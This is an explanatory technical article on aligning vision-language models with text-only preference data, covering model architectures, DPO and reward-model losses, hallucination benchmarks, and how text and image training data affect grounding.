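# Aligning Vision-Language Models with Text-Only Preference Data and Rewards

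## What preference data, rewards and vision-language models are

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about scanned documents. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides VLM training into three phases. In pre-training, the model trains on images paired with captions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate good answers to questions about images. In alignment, the last phase, it is trained towards the answers people prefer, using preference data, which are records of which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

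Much of the available preference data compares answers to text-only prompts. A team that wants to align a VLM may have several hundred thousand of these comparisons and far fewer that involve an image, so it needs to judge how much the text comparisons can help. *RoVRM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that text captures human preferences well and that these preferences carry over to other kinds of input. *MSRL* (2026) builds on that idea with a training recipe that starts with text and then needs much less image data in its final stage. How far the idea holds depends on which parts of a VLM a text comparison can change, and on which faults in an answer someone can notice without seeing the image.

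### How a vision-language model is built

The common design for a vision-language model has three parts. A vision encoder, a network already trained on images, turns the picture into a series of vectors. A projector, usually a small network, maps those vectors into the space the language model uses to represent words. The language model then processes the projected vectors together with the words of the question and writes the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls this design late fusion and gives LLaVA as an example. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on LLaVA, which is an open model family. A text-only prompt doesn't pass through the encoder or the projector, so a text-only comparison gives them no training signal.

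Natively multimodal models share more of their weights between images and text. In the design that An and colleagues call mid-fusion, a separate vision encoder feeds image features into the intermediate layers of a backbone that processes both images and text. They place Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL-3.5 in this group. In early fusion, a single transformer processes image and text tokens in one shared space from the first layer, as in Chameleon and Transfusion. Text training on an early-fusion model changes weights that also process images, which could help or hurt its image understanding. Results from LLaVA or Qwen-VL models do not show which, because those models have a separate vision encoder.

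### What makes an answer about an image good

Suppose a photograph shows a desk with a closed laptop and a white mug on it. A clock hangs on the wall behind, too far out of focus to read. A user asks what is on the desk and what time it is. Four possible answers:

| Answer | Helpful? | Honest? | Grounded in the photo? | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A closed laptop and a white mug. The clock is too blurred to read." | yes | yes | yes | none |
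| "A laptop, a mouse and a white mug. It is ten past ten." | only in appearance | no | in part | the mouse, the time |
| "A laptop." | barely | yes | yes | none |
| "Sorry, I can't make out anything in this picture." | no | no | makes no claim about the scene | none |

Helpfulness is how well an answer meets the user's request with useful and correct information. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a large set of text comparisons, gives a workable definition of honesty: a model should know what it does and does not know, and express uncertainty to match. The confident "ten past ten" fails this test. The apology also fails if the model can recognise a laptop, because it expresses more uncertainty than the model has.

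A hallucination is a claim about the image that the image does not support. The invented mouse is the kind of error a language prior produces. The language prior is what the model would predict from the words alone, for example that mice lie next to laptops or that clocks in advertisements tend to show ten past ten. Other hallucinations come from perception. Wang and colleagues give an example of a VLM labeling mangosteens as "pitaya", which they attribute to the visual similarity of the two fruits.

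Visual grounding is how much an answer's claims depend on what the image shows. It cannot be judged from a single answer. If the model also wrote "a closed laptop and a white mug" for a photograph of a bare desk, then the first answer in the table was right by luck. Coverage is the share of objects in the image that an answer mentions. The answer "A laptop." covers one of four, since the photograph also shows the desk, the mug and the clock. A model can lower its hallucination rate by writing less, so the rate means little without a coverage figure.

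GPT-4 rated each answer in the text-only dataset UltraFeedback for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026) describes VLFeedback, a dataset with images, as having scores for helpfulness, ethical considerations and visual faithfulness. Text-only data has no equivalent of the visual faithfulness score.

### How comparisons train a model

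A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one of them marked as better. In a text-only preference pair the prompt is text, and in an image preference pair it includes an image. A caption-substituted pair is a hybrid in which a written caption replaces the image.

Strong models now do much of the rating that people once did. For UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored all four answers together on a scale from 1 to 5. Four answers give six possible pairs per instruction, or about 384,000 in total. The published set has 340,025 pairs, and ties probably account for most of the difference.

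Marking image pairs requires a judge that can see the image. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sampled several answers to the same image question from one model, so that the answers would share a style and differ mainly in content. A language model split each answer into single claims, and a VLM answered a yes-or-no question about each claim with the image in view. The answer with fewer rejected claims was preferred. On the desk photograph, "a laptop, a mouse and a white mug, ten past ten" would have two claims rejected, the mouse and the time. Human judges agreed with 96.7% of the resulting pairs, but with only 66.7% when the VLM judged whole answers at once.

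The policy, meaning the model whose answers the developers want to improve, can benefit from such pairs by several routes. The older one goes through a reward model. Developers take a pre-trained language model or VLM and replace its word-predicting output layer with a head that outputs a single number r(x, y), the score of answer y to prompt x. They train it with the Bradley-Terry loss, where y⁺ is the better answer, y⁻ the worse one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

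L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Suppose the reward model gives a score of 1.5 to the careful answer about the desk and 0.5 to the answer with the invented mouse. The difference is 1, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

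Best-of-n sampling is the simplest use of a reward model. The policy writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the top one:

ŷ = argmaxᵢ r(x, yᵢ), for i = 1 … n

The four desk answers score 1.5, 0.5, −0.2 and −1.0, so the system returns the first. The policy's weights do not change, and each question requires generating n answers. The quality of the result is limited by the quality of the scoring. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, drew four answers per question from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the MM-Vet benchmark, where the model alone scored 57.8. Selecting answers with their own reward model raised the score to 58.7, while using two earlier reward models lowered it to 56.8 and 54.9.

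Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy π writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the weights to increase

J = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E is the average over the policy's own answers, π₀ is the policy before this training, KL measures how far the policy has drifted from π₀, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalised. With β = 0.1, a policy with an average reward of 1.5 and a drift of 2 reaches 1.3. A policy with a reward of 1.8 and a drift of 6 reaches only 1.2, so the objective favours the smaller change. The penalty is there because a policy can drift towards answers that score well without being good. Wang and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning depends on the margin between the reward model's scores as well as their order, whereas best-of-n sampling depends only on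 the order. For a maths problem, a program that checks the final result can supply the reward instead of a reward model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs directly and needs no separate reward model:

L = −log σ( β · log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β · log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the careful desk answer and halves that of the answer with the mouse. With β = 1, the term inside σ is log 4, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. For an image preference pair, the formula is the same except that x contains the image as well as the question. DPO usually runs on a fixed set of pairs while the policy's own answers keep changing, so the RLAIF-V team generated new pairs from the latest policy at each round. They also used the trained policy as its own reward model, with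 β · log(π/π₀) as the score. They averaged this score over the answer's tokens because the plain sum favours short answers.

### How much data of each kind exists

Wang and colleagues had more preference data for text than for images, which motivates training on text. Their text dataset, UltraFeedback, had 64,000 instructions and over 340,000 preference pairs. Their image dataset, from RLAIF-V, had about 83,000 pairs and was, to their knowledge, the largest open-source preference dataset in computer vision.

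That description no longer holds, and even in 2024 it depended on the counting method. The survey by Yu and colleagues lists VLFeedback at 80,000 items, just below RLAIF-V. But VLFeedback stores scores, and one set of scored answers yields several pairs. Zhang and colleagues drew 317,000 pairs from the dataset for *DT2IT-MRM*. *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) introduced MMPR, which is larger still, with about 3.25 million samples.

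| Set | Prompts | Size | Source of the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | text | 340,025 pairs | GPT-4 scores |
| RLAIF-V | image | about 83,000 pairs | open VLMs, claim by claim |
| VLFeedback | image | 80,000 items; 317,000 pairs | GPT-4V scores |
| MM-RLHF | image, video | 50,000 to 120,000, depending on the count | people |
| MMPR | image | about 3.25 million samples | mostly a check of the final answer |

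Image preference datasets are no longer smaller than text ones. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists 2 million usable pairs in a later version of MMPR, compared with 63,000 to 378,000 in each text dataset it tested. But about 2.5 million of MMPR's original samples come from questions with a known correct answer, and the pipeline that built them left out general questions about images and documents because simple rules cannot check those answers. According to the survey by Yu and colleagues, the worse answer in the remaining samples is a good one cut short and then continued without the image. These pairs are mainly relevant to reasoning and attention to the image, and much less to whether a reply is tactful, complete or pitched at the right level, which text datasets cover well.

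Open preference sets vary in quality as much as in coverage. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on each open set and tested each model on 6,128 comparisons. The model trained on 83,000 RLAIF-V pairs ranked 73.2% of them correctly, while the one trained on 337,000 MMPR pairs ranked only 65.9% correctly. Adding five uncleaned open sets to 470,000 pairs of their own doubled the training data but lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 75.5%. They were promoting a cleaning method, and accuracy rose on one of the three test sets, but an overall drop despite the extra data is hard to attribute to chance. Smaller sets therefore stay in use. *Omni-Reward* (2025), for example, took some of its image-question pairs from the same 83,000 RLAIF-V pairs. Big companies have large, carefully annotated sets, but they rarely publish them, according to *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models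 by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). As of 2026, reliable and varied image pairs are scarce, which the total number of available pairs does not show.

### What the benchmarks measure

Seven benchmarks recur in the experiments on VLM policies. The baseline figures are those Wang and colleagues report for LLaVA-1.5-7B before any preference training.

- Object HalBench asks for detailed image descriptions and counts the objects that are not there, both as a share of answers with at least one (baseline 50.3%) and as a share of all objects mentioned (29.0%).
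- MMHal-Bench has GPT-4 compare each answer with a human-written answer and a list of the objects in the image. It reports a hallucination rate (55.0%) and a score for informativeness (2.12).
- AMBER has a descriptive part, which reports coverage (50.3%) and a hallucination rate (37.1%), and a part with yes-or-no questions, which reports accuracy.
- LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild) has GPT-4 score answers to open questions about varied images (66.7). The score is not a percentage: GPT-4o reached 126.4.
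- MM-Instruct gives the share of answers that beat those of LLaVA-1.5-13B (46.2%).
- WildVision-Bench tests open-ended visual assistance, according to *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026).
- MM-Vet tests questions that call for several abilities at once, such as perception together with reasoning.

Benchmarks for reward models consist of image preference pairs and measure how often the model scores the better answer higher; guessing would give 50%. The three in common use are VL-RewardBench with 1,247 pairs, Multimodal RewardBench with 4,711 and MM-RLHF-RewardBench with 170. *DT2IT-MRM* tests on all 6,128 pairs. VL-RewardBench also reports separate accuracies for hallucination, general questions and reasoning, so it can reveal a reward model that ranks general answers well but misses hallucinations.

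## What a text-only preference pair can teach a model that reads images

### Which weights a text-only pair can change

Suppose a user asks in writing how to keep a desk tidy, and a rater marks one of two answers as better. With DPO, this pair pushes the model's weights in the direction

−∇L = β · (1 − σ(u)) · [ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ]

where u is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the weights. The bracket raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one. The factor 1 − σ(u) sets the size of the step. It is 0.5 before training, and it shrinks as the model learns to separate the two answers.

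In a VLM with a separate vision encoder, the weights fall into three groups: the encoder's θ_v, the projector's θ_p and the language model's θ_l. To compute log π(y|x) for a text-only prompt, the system runs the language model and nothing else. Changing a weight in the encoder or projector leaves the probability of both answers exactly as it was, so

∂L/∂θ_v = 0 and ∂L/∂θ_p = 0

and only θ_l moves. The same holds for the Bradley-Terry loss and for reinforcement learning on text prompts, because scoring an answer to a text prompt doesn't involve the encoder either. It also holds for caption-substituted pairs, since the caption enters the model as words.

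In practice there are two exceptions. Some training code attaches a blank image to text-only examples so that every example has the same format. The encoder and projector may then receive a gradient, though it does not teach them to tell images apart. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, can also change weights whose gradient is zero. Freezing the encoder and projector during the text-only phase prevents both kinds of change. The argument does not apply to early-fusion models, which have no separate encoder to leave untouched.

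### How the change reaches answers about images

The language model that learned from the desk-tidying pair also writes every answer about a photograph, so changing its layers can alter both its wording and how it uses the image. A model that learned from text to put the direct answer first will probably do so when someone asks what is on the desk. Text pairs that reward staying close to a supplied passage might also teach the model to stay closer to a supplied image. But no text-only pair penalises the model for ignoring image tokens, so the same training could weaken the influence of those tokens without affecting the loss.

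There is direct evidence that weights trained on text preferences can work with image tokens. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, started from a text-only reward model and a VLM, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, that both descend from the same language model, Llama-3.1-8B. The two share an embedding table, which turns words into vectors, and a transformer. The VLM also has an encoder and an adapter (their term for the projector), and the reward model has a scoring head. The team combined the shared parts, in the simplest version as a weighted average:

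θ_merged = λ · θ_VLM + (1 − λ) · θ_RM

The merged models kept the VLM's encoder and adapter and the reward model's scoring head, with no further training. On VL-RewardBench, the text-only reward model alone ranked 38.9% of the pairs correctly, and the best merged model ranked 59.7% correctly. Without the images, that merged model dropped to 44.5%, so it was using them even though its scoring head was trained only on text. The result is modest, since guessing gives 50%, and the merging settings were chosen using 400 image pairs from RLAIF-V.

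Zhang and colleagues found in *BaseReward* that text pairs improve reward models for image questions. Recipes such as RoVRM and MSRL train on text first in the hope of a similar effect.

### Splitting an answer's probability in two

To see what carries over, it helps to split the probability of an answer y to a question x about an image v:

log p(y | v, x) = log p(y | x) + log [ p(y | v, x) / p(y | x) ]

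The text term, log p(y | x), measures how likely the answer is from the question alone, so the language prior enters here. The remainder is the image gain, which is positive if the image makes the answer more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. A VLM can compute both terms. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *V-DPO*, computed p(y | x) by replacing the image features with zeros.

The numbers in this example are invented. The model is describing the desk photograph and has written "a closed laptop and a". The next word could be "mug", which is correct, or "mouse".

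| Next word | Probability without the image | Probability with the image | Text term | Image gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mug | 0.10 | 0.60 | −2.30 | +1.79 | −0.51 |
| mouse | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.92 | −1.39 | −2.30 |

The text term favours "mouse" by 1.39 and the image gain favours "mug" by 3.18, so "mug" leads by 1.79. Suppose text-only training includes many answers about home offices and multiplies the odds of "mouse" over "mug" by eight in any sentence about desks. That adds log 8, or 2.08, to the text term's preference for "mouse". Even if the image gain stays the same, "mouse" then leads by 0.29 and the model hallucinates. Text pairs that penalise unsupported claims could have the opposite effect.

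A text-only pair trains the text term. It never compares two answers on their image gain, because it has no image. An image preference pair does better, but only in part: its loss depends on the sum, so training can reduce the loss through the text term alone whenever the worse answer also reads worse. The way to isolate the image gain is to keep the answer the same and change the picture. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, added such a loss to DPO:

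L = −log σ( β · log[π(y|v⁺, x) / π₀(y|v⁺, x)] − β · log[π(y|v⁻, x) / π₀(y|v⁻, x)] )

Here v⁺ is the original image and v⁻ is a cropped version with less of the relevant information. The question and answer are the same on both sides, so the text term cancels and only the difference in image gain remains. Text-only datasets cannot supply such pairs because the two sides differ only in the image.

### A reward model that cannot see the image

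The same division matters for reward models. Consider an illustrative test set of 100 image preference pairs. In 60 of them, clarity or general knowledge decides which answer is better. In the other 40, the answer depends on a fact in the image, such as whether there is a mouse on the desk. A reward model trained only on text gets 80% of the 60 right. If it guesses on the other 40, it gets half of them right, and its overall accuracy is

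0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%

A developer might consider 68% good enough to start training the policy. But guessing is an optimistic assumption. VLMs often hallucinate the detail that the words make likely, and a reward model trained on text may find that detail just as plausible. An answer with a mouse in it also reads as more complete. If the reward model is right on only 30% of the image-dependent pairs, overall accuracy is

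0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%

This 60% overall accuracy is still above chance, but on visual grounding the reward is worse than chance. Given two answers that differ only in an invented detail, best-of-n sampling would pick the invented one 70% of the time. Reinforcement learning on that score would teach the policy to hallucinate. A different reward model, with 50% accuracy on the text-decided pairs and 75% on the image-dependent ones, would also score 60% overall but would push the policy towards answers that match the image.

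Li and colleagues measured something close to the 30% in this example. Their text-only reward model had these accuracies on the three parts of VL-RewardBench, shown here with their best merged model and with Skywork-VL-Reward, a 7B vision-language reward model whose results come from *Learning What Matters* (2026):

| Reward model | General questions | Hallucination | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
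| Text-only | 43.2% | 31.4% | 54.1% |
| Text-only, merged into a VLM | 49.2% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 65.75% | 79.84% | 60.88% |

VL-RewardBench consists of deliberately difficult cases, so 31.4% probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary pairs. The differences between the columns are more informative than the exact value. The gap between the text-only model and Skywork-VL-Reward is 48 points on hallucination and 7 on reasoning. When Li and colleagues had the VLM describe each image and gave the description to the text-only reward model, its accuracy on hallucination rose only to 37.8%. The description leaves out any object the VLM misses and includes any object it invents.

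The team also tried best-of-n sampling with eight answers per question. On the standard version of MMMU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, the merged model that did best on VL-RewardBench picked the correct answer 30.3% of the time with the image and 32.1% without it. The team thinks this is because the questions emphasise reasoning, where coherent text matters more to the score than the picture.

Even reward models that take images can have the same overall accuracy and still differ in this way. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes two scoring heads on the same frozen Qwen3-VL model. Each learned to score a web caption above an altered version of it, using a different half of the alterations. They tied on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations. In another experiment, retraining a head on the policy's own checked answers reduced hallucination in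 captions by 5.1 points but lowered the head's score on every reward benchmark.

### How strongly the words alone decide

Xie and colleagues tested how much LLaVA-1.5-7B relies on the text term. For pairs of one accurate and one hallucinated answer, they computed the difference in log-likelihood between the two answers, with and without the image. Before preference training, the distributions of these differences had the same shape in both conditions. They concluded that the text-only likelihoods largely determined which answer the model favoured. This evidence is only suggestive, because the same pair can fall at different places in two distributions of the same shape.

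The V-DPO paper reports training a model on 5,000 preference pairs with images and measuring how far the gap between the accurate and hallucinated answers moved. With ordinary DPO, the gap computed without the image shifted by 7.58, so part of the preference the model learned from image pairs did not depend on the image. V-DPO adds a reward for answers whose probability with the image differs from their probability without it, which reduced the text-only shift to 6.35. On pairs with two different images and the same answer, where the text-only shift is always zero because the answer does not change, V-DPO moved the gap by 11.01 and DPO by 9.37.

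The effect on hallucination depended on the training data. Before training, the hallucination rate on AMBER was 36.4%. Training on the team's synthetic pairs, which include edited images showing unexpected objects, lowered it to 33.6% with DPO and 30.8% with V-DPO, while coverage fell from 51.0% to 49.1%. Training on 5,000 pairs from the human-annotated RLHF-V dataset lowered the hallucination rate to 27.3% with both methods.

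V-DPO needs a reliable estimate of p(y | x), but that estimate drifted during training because every training example had an image. In an ablation, Xie and colleagues took the estimate from the model before V-DPO training instead, and object hallucination fell slightly further, from 6.6% to 6.3% on the synthetic data and from 5.6% to 5.2% on RLHF-V. They suggested adding text-only preference data to keep the estimate reliable. They also noted that their data left out pairs in which fluency decides the preference, where the language prior helps.

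In the mDPO experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Bunny, a 3B VLM, on 10,000 image preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. Overall scores on MMHal-Bench, which GPT-4 grades, were about the same, with the image-free run perhaps slightly ahead. Removing the images made the pairs text-only, so ordinary DPO gained little or nothing from the images in this comparison, which covers only one small model and one benchmark.

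Adding the loss that varies the image, together with a term that stops the better answer's probability from falling, made a much larger difference:

| Model | Training | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B | none | 2.11 | 58% | 75.6% |
| Bunny 3B | DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 74.1% |
| Bunny 3B | mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 2.19 | 57% | 51.8% |
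| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | mDPO | 2.39 | 54% | 52.4% |

Part of Bunny's improvement came with a loss of coverage, though its quality score also rose. For LLaVA, ordinary DPO on image pairs made hallucination worse on this benchmark, so including an image in every training example does not guarantee that a model learns to use it.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a reason in *P2-DPO*. They call a pair vision-agnostic if its two answers differ only through an edit to the text. Both answers then rely on the image to about the same degree, so their effects on the weights that mainly handle vision largely cancel in the DPO gradient. The net effect is small for a vision-agnostic pair, whereas for a text-only pair it is exactly zero in the encoder. They present part of this argument as heuristic. They instead generate the better answer from an enhanced image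 and the worse one from a degraded image. *PEA-DPO* (2026) distinguishes two failures that can remain after multimodal DPO. A model may respond the same way to a helpful and an unhelpful image, or it may fail to produce the right answer reliably even with the helpful one.

Easy pairs are another possible cause. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on pairs with images, drawn from a set of 180,000. Ordinary DPO reduced hallucination but lowered scores on general image benchmarks, and the model learned mostly from pairs whose answers were easy to tell apart. If the wording alone reveals the worse answer, a model doesn't need to check the image, although their experiments don't isolate that cause.

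A language prior can also interfere before any preference training. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Proxy Alignment*, trained VLMs on image captions and tracked the loss word by word. With long, detailed captions, a model built on Qwen2.5-7B adapted to the caption style while its loss on visually relevant words rose. Its average accuracy across eight benchmarks was 49.0, compared with 49.9 for simpler captions. To fix this, they first train a copy of the language model on the captions alone, so that it absorbs the style, and freeze it. They then train the projector with the images and finally put the original language model back. Together with extra weight on words that depend on the image, this raised the average to 51.7. Text-only training helped grounding here because the copy had already learned the caption style, which left the projector to learn the link between image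 and words.

Preference training can also unpredictably shift how much a model relies on text versus images. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reports how Qwen2.5-VL-7B responds when text and an image give contradictory evidence. Before preference training, the model tended to follow whichever came last. DPO on 1,834 pairs made it less likely to follow a misleading image overall, but further strengthened its preference for the text when the text came after the image.

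These results also bear on how to read benchmark gains, because many questions about images are partly answerable without them. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) measures this with the share of accuracy that survives removing the image, after a correction for guessing:

ρ = (a_blind − c) / (a_image − c)

Here a_blind and a_image are the accuracies without and with the image, and c is the accuracy of guessing. Without images, Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy on ordinary free-form questions and InternVL3-9B kept about half, but both scored exactly zero on a task built to require grounding. A text-only pair could therefore raise a model's score on ordinary image questions by improving the text term, without improving its score on the grounding task.

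### Image pairs can change the vision encoder itself

Text-only pairs leave the vision encoder unchanged. Song, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, measured the effect of image pairs on it. They built VLMs from Qwen2.5 language models and SigLIP2 vision encoders and trained all the weights on 20,000 image preference pairs, using DPO for one version and SFT on the better answers for the other. They then detached the encoder and trained a simple classifier on its output to test how well it could recognise objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

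The encoders from DPO were 1.83 points more accurate than those from SFT in one configuration and 1.96 in another. They were also better at marking which part of an image belongs to which object. In the encoder, the training signal from DPO concentrated on the image regions relevant to the question, while the signal from SFT was more scattered. A separate experiment with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, gave a similar gain of 1.93 points over SFT on ImageNet. The DPO encoder also did better with a different language model. A SigLIP2 encoder trained with DPO and attached to a fresh language model averaged 55.6 on image benchmarks, compared with 54.6 after SFT and 52.4 for the original encoder.

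As Song and colleagues acknowledge, DPO had more to learn from than SFT in this comparison because it also saw the worse answers. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that image pairs barely affect the vision weights. The data may explain the difference. The 20,000 pairs came from MMPR, whose continuations generated without the image depend less on the picture than the better answers do. By the argument in *P2-DPO*, such pairs should produce a strong visual signal.

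Many recipes keep the vision encoder frozen throughout training, so preference pairs with images can't improve it. Those pairs can still train the projector and the language model's use of image tokens.

The benchmark gains in the same study depended on the type of question. With one mid-sized encoder, DPO beat SFT by 4.2 points on reading text and charts and by 2.4 points on questions about fine visual detail. The gains were marginal on questions that rely mainly on knowledge, for example 0.3 points.

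### Which behaviours should carry over

The table gives predictions for eight behaviours in a VLM with a separate vision encoder, based on the split between text term and image gain. A particular model or dataset may not match them.

| Behaviour | What makes one answer better | Predicted transfer from text-only pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | The wording | Strong |
| Structure | The order and layout of the answer | Strong |
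| Instruction following | The request, which is text | Strong for length and format; weaker if the instruction refers to part of the image |
| General knowledge | Facts from outside the image | Good once the model has recognised the subject; harmful if the picture shows an exception to the usual fact |
| Admitting doubt | Whether the image shows enough to answer | Partial: the model can learn to express doubt, but not to notice that a clock is too blurred to read |
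| Counting | The number of objects in the image | Little; the model may give a typical number |
| Object naming | What the object looks like | Little or none for recognition; negative if training strengthens a wrong guess, such as the mouse on the desk |
| Reading text in images | The shapes of the letters | Little for recognition, some for using the text once the model has read it; an unusual spelling may turn into a common one |

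## Adding text-only data when training the model itself

The simplest way to use text-only data is to mix it into the policy's own training. Developers can add text questions with good answers to SFT, or text-only preference pairs to DPO. They usually do this because a language model tends to get worse at ordinary text prompts when developers turn it into a VLM, and text-only examples can repair most of that loss. It is much less certain that they also make answers about images more helpful.

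### How visual fine-tuning harms text answers

*OmniAlign-V* (Zhao, Ding et al., 2025) compares six VLMs with the language models they were built from on text prompts. AlpacaEval-V2 and ArenaHard report how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answer to GPT-4's. AlignBench scores answers to Chinese prompts. In each cell, the first number is for the language model and the second is for the VLM.

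| Language model | VLM | AlpacaEval-V2 | ArenaHard | AlignBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-7B | InternVL2-8B | 27.58 → 3.35 | 27.06 → 4.65 | 6.36 → 4.04 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | LLaVA design, trained by the team | 27.58 → 4.22 | 27.06 → 4.93 | 6.36 → 4.66 |
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | 24.47 → 3.85 | 32.84 → 6.46 | 6.02 → 4.92 |
| Llama-3-8B | MiniCPM-V2.5 | 30.19 → 7.33 | 31.96 → 8.05 | 4.88 → 3.84 |
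| InternLM2-20B | InternVL2-26B | 43.35 → 5.34 | 33.75 → 11.25 | 5.49 → 4.39 |
| Hermes-2-Llama-3-70B | InternVL2-76B | 46.09 → 8.32 | 57.40 → 16.17 | 5.72 → 4.33 |

The second row is the most informative because the team did that fine-tuning themselves and knew exactly what went into it. They used LLaVA-Next-778k, a public set of about 778,000 examples, most of them questions about images. The other VLMs came from different developers and were trained on different data, yet they lost a similar share of the original score on AlpacaEval-V2, between 76% and 88%. The largest model lost about as much as the small ones.

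Zhao and colleagues suggested two causes. The fine-tuning data may contain too few text-only examples, or poor ones. Many of the image examples also come from older question-answering datasets with simple questions and answers of a few words, and a model trained on hundreds of thousands of these may start to answer text prompts just as briefly.

There is some evidence for the second cause. *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions* (2025) reports that rewriting the image instructions in the style of the language model about to be trained raised scores on two text benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, for every model tested. The rewritten data also raised scores on an image benchmark, LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild), from 63.4 to 67.5 for LLaVA-7B and from 70.5 to 72.3 for Qwen-VL. When each model instead trained on the version rewritten for the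 other, the scores were only 63.8 and 71.0, so most of the gain came from matching the model's own writing style, and general polish contributed little. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that image data with longer, open-ended answers raised text scores even after they removed every text-only example.

Training on image data can harm some text skills more than others. Song and colleagues tested their VLMs on text-only benchmarks after this training. The DPO versions beat the SFT versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but the pattern differed on HellaSwag (common sense) and GSM8K (school maths). The researchers suspect that MMLU overlaps with the science and document questions in their image pairs. A developer who checks only multiple-choice tests could miss a large drop in the quality of open-ended answers.

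### How the mixing works

SFT minimises the negative log-probability of a given good answer. If a share α of the examples is text-only, the loss is

L = (1 − α) · E_image[ −log π(y | v, x) ] + α · E_text[ −log π(y | x) ]

where v is the image, x the question and y the answer. For DPO, each term becomes the DPO loss on the corresponding kind of pair. Only the first term can train the encoder and projector.

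A developer can add text examples to the image data or replace some image examples with them. If the total is fixed at 186,000 examples, making 75% of them text leaves 46,500 with images. Adding 40,000 text examples to 738,000 with images keeps all the image data and makes training slightly longer.

The share of examples that are text-only may not reflect their influence on training, because SFT code commonly averages the loss over answer tokens. If we assume that the 738,000 image answers average 20 tokens and the 40,000 text answers average 300, the text examples are 5% of the data but account for 12 million of 26.8 million answer tokens, or 45%. Doubling the text examples to 80,000 raises that to 62%. Replacing short chats with long ones also increases the text's share of tokens, even if the number of examples stays the same.

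DPO's loss measures change relative to a reference model π₀, which for a VLM is normally the model after visual SFT, when its text answers have already got worse. Text-only pairs must then move the model away from π₀ to restore the quality of those answers. Mixing text examples into SFT can prevent much of this damage.

### Better text data and slightly worse image scores

Zhao and colleagues tested whether better text data would help a VLM with images as well as text. About 40,000 examples in LLaVA-Next-778k are text-only conversations from ShareGPT, which the team considered outdated and of low quality. They replaced these with newer SFT text data, either 40,000 examples from Magpie or 40,000 or 80,000 from Condor, and kept the other 738,000 examples. They then trained a VLM of the LLaVA design, built on InternLM2.5-7B, on each mixture.

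| Text-only data | AlpacaEval-V2 | ArenaHard | AlignBench | WildVision | MM-Vet | MMBench | AI2D | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT, 40k | 31.7 | 21.6 | 4.7 | 18.4 | 41.2 | 73.7 | 74.2 | 39.7 |
| Magpie, 40k | 65.5 | 44.6 | 4.5 | 16.8 | 37.7 | 73.1 | 73.4 | 38.7 |
| Condor, 40k | 72.9 | 55.7 | 5.6 | 16.8 | 38.3 | 72.6 | 73.6 | 38.5 |
| Condor, 80k | 75.2 | 55.7 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 38.3 | 72.6 | 74.0 | 37.6 |

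The first three columns are text benchmarks, and the rest use images. The AlpacaEval-V2 and ArenaHard figures are win rates against GPT-3.5, a weaker opponent than the one in the previous table, so the two tables are not comparable on these benchmarks. Against GPT-3.5, the original InternLM2.5-7B, the VLM's language model, scores 78.3 on AlpacaEval-V2 and 47.5 on ArenaHard. Adding the 80,000 Condor examples brought the VLM's score almost back to that level on AlpacaEval-V2 and above it on ArenaHard.

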